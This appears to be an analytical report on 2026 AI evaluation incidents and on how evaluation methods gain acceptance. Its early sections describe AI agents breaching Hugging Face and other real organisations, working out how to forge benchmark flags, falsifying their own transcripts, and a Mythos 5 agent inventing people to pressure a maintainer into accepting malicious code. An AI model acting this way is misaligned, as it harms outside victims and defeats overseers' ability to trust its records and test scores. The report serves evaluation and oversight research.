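OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face breach but didn't act on them in time, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to go public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and attributed them to an autonomous AI system before it knew which model was responsible.

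The explanation of the agents' motive also changed. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues, who had over a thousand transcripts to read, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Early accounts of an incident are therefore a poor basis for claims about why a model did something.

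### What a high score would have meant

According to Greenblatt's summary (2026) of the investigation, the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, the strings that prove a successful attack, so an agent could produce the right flag without attacking anything. They didn't use the cheat because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify flags obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such check, and the cheat would have worked.

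Suppose a model could honestly solve 40 of 100 tasks, and 10 of the rest were impossible. If every agent had submitted a calculated flag, the model would have scored 100%. That score would have been evidence of some ingenuity, but not of how well the model exploits vulnerabilities.

Nobody knew which tasks were impossible, so passes on them didn't expose the cheating. Evaluators could add a few tasks they know are impossible, since only cheating or a scoring error can produce a pass on one. But impossible tasks also seem to provoke cheating, so evaluators should use them only where an agent can't reach real systems.

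A low score would also have been misleading, because an agent that spent its whole run on the attack and never captured its own flag would count as a failure, even though it had helped break into a company.

Testing the agents one at a time also would not have measured what they could do together. The earlier formula for repeated attempts treats each attempt as separate, but these agents divided up the work and shared what they learned. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

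Evaluators usually catch cheating by reading transcripts, but the agents also researched how to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained small successful falsifications. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Later investigations may be even harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people reconstruct what a model did are weakening.

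Even with all these records, nobody can give a single rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were less than 4% of the total but 58% of those that used the message board. The 700 cases also weren't independent, because the agents were persuading and directing one another. The internal model had trained during the weeks when an earlier message board existed, and may have learned the behaviour there. If so, the incident is weaker evidence about models that trained without one.

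It also provides little evidence about OpenAI's customers, who use models with safeguards that were missing here. It is most directly relevant to the risk from powerful models used inside the company that builds them.

### Anthropic's breaches and AISI's own incident

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the production systems of three organisations. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. The Greek news site Reporter.gr, in *Anthropic's AI created fake identities to deceive people*, also attributes the breaches partly to an operational error. Because of that error, the breaches are better evidence of what the models can do to a real network than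 of whether they would choose to attack one.

AISI's incident, mentioned earlier, came in the same week. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models through a challenge 122 times, deliberately giving the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, most of them part of a long effort by one Mythos 5 agent. That agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

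Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) rightly warns that these are counts, not rates, but AISI reports how many runs each model had, so the rates can be roughly compared.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
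| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |

If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because that calculation treats the runs as independent, and some agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope, and AISI hasn't shown that both models got that prompt equally often.

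The agent seems to have suspected that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) quotes reasoning in which it concluded that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". Even so, it went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

In October AISI and Anthropic replayed the incident with some of the missing controls. AISI edited the model's summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this didn't lower the rate of attacks. Mythos 5 would agree that an attack was harmful and then carry it out, and when it was wrong about whether a target was real, its mistake was always to think the target was simulated. AISI calls this motivated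 reasoning. These results make a simple misunderstanding less likely, though the model was still reading a summary that researchers had written and may have doubted it.

Anthropic restarted the run from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The original attack was therefore no fluke, given the situation the agent was in. But the overall rate is

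chance of reaching that situation × chance of attacking once there.

If only one of the 43 runs reached it, the first factor is about 2%, though plausibly anywhere from 0.1% to 12%. The overall rate for this task would then be around 2%, and nobody knows the rate for other work.

### Did earlier tests predict any of this?

AISI had already concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks. Capability tests therefore predicted fairly well that a later model in the same family would succeed in attacking real organisations.

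Tests had also shown that the models cheat. In June METR found so much cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol that no single estimate of the model's time horizon meant much. On 21 July AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The first unsanctioned actions in AISI's own incident came four days later.

METR and AISI had measured how well models hack and how often they cheat, but separately. With hindsight, it seems obvious that a model that is good at hacking and often cheats will sometimes cheat by hacking. Still, neither result showed that a model would attack strangers to solve a test problem, and AISI admits that what it saw was more severe than anything it had anticipated.

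AISI had also been watching for a different danger, that agents would break out of their sandboxes. In March it released a benchmark that tests whether they can, and in April it reported that an agent inside a sandbox had identified the institute by name. No agent tried to break out during the July incident, since AISI had already given them a way to reach the internet. The institute had accepted that risk with weaker models and says it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

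Outsiders had no system card for the internal model that drove the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't plan to release the model. The best predictor of the attack was OpenAI's own record of what its agents had done in May and June. That is a strong argument for METR's proposal that companies log such events, though a log is useful only if somebody with the authority to stop a run reads it.

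Tests built after an incident can't show whether tests predict behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked OpenAI's decoy in more than half of runs, but OpenAI designed the decoy with the incident in mind. A fair check needs a prediction made in advance. In OpenAI's replay of office work, a monitor gave GPT-6 Astra a severe flag on 0.063% of tasks. OpenAI could treat that rate as a prediction, apply the same monitor to the model's real work over the following months, and publish both rates.

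### What secure testing costs

After its incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. Evaluators now have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and new monitoring can flag or block an agent's actions while the agent works. AISI also checks that a task is solvable by the intended route, which addresses one cause of the incident. It had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour by the time iTnews reported on the incident.

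OpenAI went further and cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models use a large store of saved web pages instead, and that OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for most evaluation too. OpenAI had kept a few connections open for purposes such as logging, but Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that its own testing agents found weaknesses in almost every one. Physically separating the data centres would be safer, but former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, quoted in Lowyat.NET's *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, says research teams would then have to work on site, and he doubts the extra security would be worth it.

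How much realism a test loses without internet access depends on what it measures. AISI gave its agents access because a human attacker would have it. An agent without access can't download a tool or look up a recently published flaw, so its failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. This may not matter much for the strongest models, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy offline in every run they completed. It matters more for a model close to a capability threshold, where one missing tool could decide the result. Evaluators could estimate the effect by running older, less dangerous models on the same tasks with and without access, then add the difference to their safety margin.

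Tests of behaviour lose more from using a saved copy of the web, because it doesn't answer messages or approve code, so an agent can't deceive anyone through it. Evaluators have to simulate the people, as AISI did when it tested Astra, and the model may notice that they aren't real. Protecting the public from these tests therefore means that evaluators learn less about how a model treats people it believes to be real. That trade-off seems well worth making, but it makes carefully recorded incidents more valuable.

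### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Incidents provide little evidence about gradual changes, such as how much AI speeds up the development of better AI. Companies hold most of the evidence on that question. METR's *Featured Research* lists several reviews that METR has carried out with developers' cooperation since 2025. METR accepts no payment for these reviews. The most ambitious took place at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026.

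METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the findings, reports that METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is METR's overall judgement and is wider than the statistical interval for its main measurement.

The measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about the trend in scores, but not about whether benchmark scores are a good measure of progress. Most benchmarks consist of work that software can check, so this estimate may be too high for tasks that need judgement.

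The cause was harder to find because METR compared Anthropic with the company's own past, so anything else that changed in late 2025 could also explain the faster pace. METR had figures on training compute, staff numbers and the efficiency of training methods. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part at first.

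"Most" is consistent with a wide range of contributions from AI. If the pace has doubled and the contributions are additive, AI accounts for more than half of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at less than 1.5 times the old rate without it. If the pace is 1.3 times the old one, AI's contribution could be as small as 0.15 times the old rate.

METR also used about 15 interviews, staff surveys, counts of code written and records of spending on AI agents. Staff reported dramatic benefits, which is consistent with a doubling but doesn't show that one occurred. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and people struggle to judge such effects accurately. Similar doubts apply here, and METR says its own survey evidence is hard to interpret.

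Readers can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and before publication Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on that material. Anthropic also withheld a small amount of information from METR itself and kept some sensitive topics out of the interviews.

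The claim that progress has sped up deserves the most confidence because it rests on a published estimate and a stated method, but outsiders can't reproduce it. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's internal models rule out the possibility that there was one jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in pace. Outsiders can't test those models, and he notes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that this is what happened. The claim is more credible because neither METR's team nor Greenblatt at Redwood Research had expected much acceleration. Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

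The share due to AI is less certain, because it depends on METR's judgement about causes that outsiders can't examine. METR's finding that nothing seems likely to slow progress in the next 12 months is the hardest to rely on, because Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis and METR says its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

The uncertainty matters for Anthropic's safety framework, which has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra, who works at METR but describes this as her own reading of the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Her view would be hard to defend if the true figure is at the lower end of METR's range, where the pace is 1.3 times the old rate and AI caused only part of the increase.

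## How researchers come to agree on a method

Outsiders can't check most of what METR saw at Anthropic, so their confidence in its report depends on how much they trust its methods. Readers of other evaluations are often in the same position, and many rely on whether researchers accept the method. Acceptance can mean that researchers say they trust a method, that organisations use it to make decisions, or that official bodies include it in their guidance.

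A researcher's stated trust in a method is informative if she has seen it fail as well as succeed, and less so if she invented it. When a company bases decisions on a test, somebody there thought it was worth the cost, perhaps only because it was cheap or because last year's report used it. Several people have usually checked guidance for obvious mistakes and agreed on its wording, but they may have kept only the advice that nobody objected to. A method could be trusted by researchers, used by companies and recommended in guidance, and still measure the wrong thing.

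### What researchers say

The most relevant survey is *Expert Survey* (2025), from the think tank IAPS. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. These participants scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance (whether solving its problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm) and tractability (whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress). The ranking multiplies each area's two average scores.

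| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Weapons evaluations (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
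| Hacking evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

According to the summary in IAPS's *Expert Survey*, six of the ten highest-ranked areas concern the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. But the ranking is fragile. If one of the three people who rated the importance of weapons evaluations had answered a point lower, that area would have dropped from second place to fifth at best. The invitations went mainly to people who had published on these areas, and respondents rated only areas they knew, so some of the people who rated evaluations highly probably build them. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as directional.

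The survey also measured research priorities rather than trust. A respondent might give biological evaluations the highest rating because the current ones work badly and $10 million would fix many of their problems. No survey seems to ask researchers how much they trust a cyber range or a human trial. The earlier surveys that O'Brien and colleagues cite cover governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety.

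That leaves statements by individuals, some more critical of evaluations than others. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that results get less accurate as systems become more complex. Dan Selsam of OpenAI has written that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate how models act when they believe nobody is watching. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, makes a similar complaint in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group called the AI Evaluator Forum, says evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its systems. Both views may be right, since the best available evidence can still be poor. But journalists chose whom to quote, so these remarks don't show how common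 either view is.

### What companies do with the results

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* names METR's time horizon and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test among the independent evaluations that supplement its own. This shows that OpenAI thinks the tests are worth running, but not that a result has ever changed the company's plans.

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh and two colleagues looked for such changes. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 separate findings. They classed 211 as possible safety hazards in an identifiable model or developer. For 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response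 linked to the finding. They found policy uptake for 40 of the 211 hazards, with binding action in only one case.

The study defines a response strictly, so if a company quietly retrained its model after reading a report, that would count as no response. A company may also have had good reasons to think a finding was wrong. The 86% is therefore better read as an upper limit on how often companies ignored a serious finding than as an estimate. Still, if companies rarely say what they did about outside findings, their behaviour is little evidence that they trust outside tests. The clearest public decisions of 2026, to call GPT-6 Astra Critical and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, relied largely on tests that OpenAI ran or commissioned itself.

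### From San Diego to Seoul

Acceptance of a method is easiest to trace in official guidance, because the drafts are dated. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that there was no agreed terminology or set of methods for evaluating large general-purpose models. In November of that year, government bodies from several countries formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to compare their approaches. In their first joint exercise, the members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to find out where their methods differed, and they didn't expect to learn much about the model.

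In December 2025 the network met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. CAISI, the part of the US standards agency NIST that works on AI evaluation, hosted the meeting, and companies and technical organisations also took part. The members dropped "safety" from the network's name, which became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

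CAISI published draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. The draft covers the process from choosing a benchmark to reporting the result. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and invited comments until 31 March. It asked, among other things, which of the draft's practices were established and which were still emerging.

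Two weeks after the draft, the network published what its members had agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that few researchers would object to. For example, evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before running it, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They should also check transcripts even when money is short, report uncertainty, and consider how a model performs in different languages and cultures.

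The ten members didn't arrive at the eight points independently, because one of them, CAISI, was already writing the text they agreed with. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's existing work, including the January draft. By the agency's own account, CAISI also founded the network and will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" there. The other members may well have agreed because the draft was good.

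The effect of the public comments is harder to trace, because CAISI doesn't plan to publish them. The Princeton researchers, who wanted evaluators to run each task several times, released their own comment, but outsiders can't easily find out what companies asked for or which suggestions CAISI rejected.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul, this time with civil society groups as well as companies, and completed its first guidance document. *Best Practice* builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the January draft. It is much more specific than the February list. In February the members had agreed only that evaluators may need to adjust prompts and settings, while the new document gives a procedure for doing so, including separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring.

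They also settled whether evaluators must use the same prompts when comparing two models, a question on which evaluators could reasonably differ. The scoring must be identical, but the prompts needn't be. An evaluator who wants to find out what each model can do at its best can use different prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to the other. An evaluator who wants to compare how well models respond to a particular prompt should keep the prompt and settings the same.

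The document also has a glossary, which is progress since 2024, but NAAIMES uses "capability elicitation" for what the NIST draft calls "performance optimisation".

### What the agreed document leaves out

The July document covers automated evaluations that already exist, mostly question sets. It excludes agent evaluations, propensity tests, trials with human users, expert assessments, and attempts to break a model's safeguards. It also doesn't cover how to build a new evaluation or how to interpret the results.

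The network sensibly started with automated tests, because a new evaluator will probably run those first. It refers readers to several other sources for agents, including a protocol by METR, and to RAND's suggestions for human trials. It offers no references for propensity tests or expert assessments. So the ten members have agreed on detailed guidance for only one of the six main families of method, question sets.

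Leaving out interpretation matters even more for decisions. Two institutes could follow every step in the document, both find that a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks, and disagree completely about whether it is safe to release. The agreed practices help establish that the set-up was adequate and the score was genuine. They are less help in judging whether the tasks represent a real attack, and hardly any help in judging what the score means for people outside the test.

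In February the network's members hadn't agreed on whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the thing measured could lead to real harm. Some outside evaluators use them, but people at the San Diego meeting pointed out that not every evaluation is meant to measure risk. Dangerous capability evaluations are, though many benchmarks aren't. By July the network was advising evaluators to draw on threat models when a benchmark is related to the ability they're studying but doesn't measure it directly.

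UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that individual members have published to some of the other open questions. France's institute recommends that evaluators with little money first ask which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems, not only the models inside them. Canada's contribution, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, argues for as much transparency as possible, with exceptions for material such as weapons questions and successful jailbreaks. These are the views of individual institutes, and the network hasn't adopted them as guidance.

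The network plans to take up agents next. Agreement will be harder to reach there, because evaluators will have to decide things like how large a budget to allow, which harness to use, and how to score a run in which the model cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol had three very different time horizons depending only on how its cheating was scored.

### Other guidance

Several other texts cover parts of what the network left out. The *STREAM* reporting standard comes closest to covering interpretation. It has 28 criteria for chemical and biological benchmarks, and readers can grade a company's report on each as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. Under the standard, a developer should state which score would rule a capability in or out, and whether it chose that score before running the test. The developer should also disclose how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, and any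 notable disagreement about them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* gives an example of such a statement. An imagined developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has them, and would lead to further tests. The developer's reason is that the test is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. An argument from inability depends on this kind of reasoning, and stating it lets critics dispute a specific claim.

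But *STREAM* covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test if it described the test fully enough for readers to see its flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, has written four technical reports on how its members carry out their safety frameworks. Its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside testing as a way to confirm a company's own assessment "where appropriate". The Forum also tries to influence official standards. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST for a separate appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and referred the agency to the four reports.

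OpenAI published its playbook for outside evaluators in May 2026, and says it hopes to inform national and international standards. The company sorts claims into three types, each with its own set-up. To find out what a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should attack them as hard as the expected adversary would. Claims about propensity don't fit any of these types, and OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test them.

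NIST's newest draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), introduces AI 200-2, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design assessments of any AI system, from a simple statistical model to an agent. It could help a hospital choose software, for example, and isn't specifically about dangerous capabilities.

| Text | Authors | Process | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
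| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Published by the European Commission | Developers choose whether to sign | Requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility |
| *STREAM (ChemBio)* | Eight researchers, six of them at METR, SecureBio or GovAI | 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and companies commented on drafts | Reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks |
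| Frontier Model Forum's four reports | An industry body | Describe the practices of member companies | Thresholds, capability tests, mitigations and outside assessments |
| Playbook for outside evaluators | OpenAI | Draws on the company's work with evaluators | Capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between models |
| Draft AI 200-2 | NIST | Public comments from August to October 2026 | Assessment of AI systems in general |

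The Code of Practice has the most legal weight because of its link to the AI Act, but its three requirements are broad, and the more detailed texts are all voluntary. A developer and a regulator could both accept that a test needs external validity and still disagree about whether a particular cyber range has it.

### Does agreement track validity?

Researchers seem to agree first on methods that are cheap and easy to standardise, rather than on those with the best evidence behind them. Automated benchmarks have the most guidance, yet only about half of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Randomised trials are much better at showing that a model caused a change in what people can do, but RAND still calls its suggestions for them preliminary. The network warns of a related danger in its own document, that automation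 can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score.

The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests that researchers' acceptance of a method does respond to evidence, but late. Developers were already reporting scores on it, and later on SWE-bench Pro, when audits exposed the faulty tasks. Their use of the benchmarks showed that these were convenient and allowed comparisons, but it took audits to show how many of the tasks were sound.

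The same few organisations also appear again and again. METR and SecureBio staff helped write *STREAM*, the network refers readers to METR's protocol and AISI's work on elicitation, and OpenAI's playbook relies on examples from METR, AISI and Apollo. When such texts agree, a reader shouldn't count each one as a separate vote. If *n* equally reliable judges have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is worth about

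*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. Nobody knows the correlation between the ten members of the network. At 0.5, they would be worth fewer than two.

Abdu and Jacobs argue in a law journal that developers use evaluations as a tool for building models, but policymakers cite those evaluations as if they had gone through the deliberation that produces a standard. The funder Open Philanthropy has also judged that capability evaluations are not on track to play the role people expect of them.

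Much of the agreed advice came from outside this field. Statisticians and psychologists long ago justified keeping final tasks separate from the ones used for tuning, and checking an automated grader against human judgement. These practices would be sound even if a single company had written the whole document. The formula for correlated judges therefore matters much less for this advice than for newer claims, such as the claim that a certain virology score is a good sign of danger, because the evidence for those is mostly the judges' opinion. The network also states what its guidance doesn't cover, so a policymaker who treats it as a complete standard has misread it.

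Abdu and Jacobs' criticism is stronger when a company cites a test result as if agreement on testing practices also settled what the result means. Agreement between separate teams that used different tasks would be more persuasive about a result's meaning than another shared document. For example, AISI and Lyptus Research both found that hacking time horizons were doubling about every five months. But both relied on estimates of how long the tasks take people, so a flaw in that approach could mislead both teams.

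### Who grants access and who pays

Developers can influence which methods succeed by deciding who can test a model before release and for how long. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment, but then got only four days. NPR found this in SecureBio's disclosure under AEF-1, a voluntary standard in which evaluators answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days. A short deadline favours question sets, which an evaluator can run in an afternoon, over trials that take weeks. Some methods may be common in pre-release reports partly because they fit the schedule.

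Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. An evaluator who refuses poor terms may not see the model at all. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at those companies, and it shares a building with others.

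In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives see existing evaluators as too closely tied to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies.

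There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so links like these are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, points out that people with the necessary expertise will usually have met during their careers. METR has also reported how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey, even though its access gave it reasons to soften both conclusions. This is some evidence that its ties haven't made it uncritical, but outsiders can't know what it might have written without them.

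Bringing in larger firms creates different conflicts of interest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies, and the announcements didn't mention this potential conflict. Such an evaluator may be less close to AI researchers than METR is but have more money at stake.

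Kokotajlo wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the EU's Code already asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, but NPR reports that no law currently makes outside evaluation mandatory. Casper and colleagues would borrow more from industries such as drugs and transport, where oversight bodies have formal procedures for getting access and following up on what they find. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. That could happen if a law required an assessment but let the developer choose the assessor, the method and the deadline. Guaranteeing at least 20 working days for an evaluation would be a modest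 first step and would make some of the slower methods possible before release.
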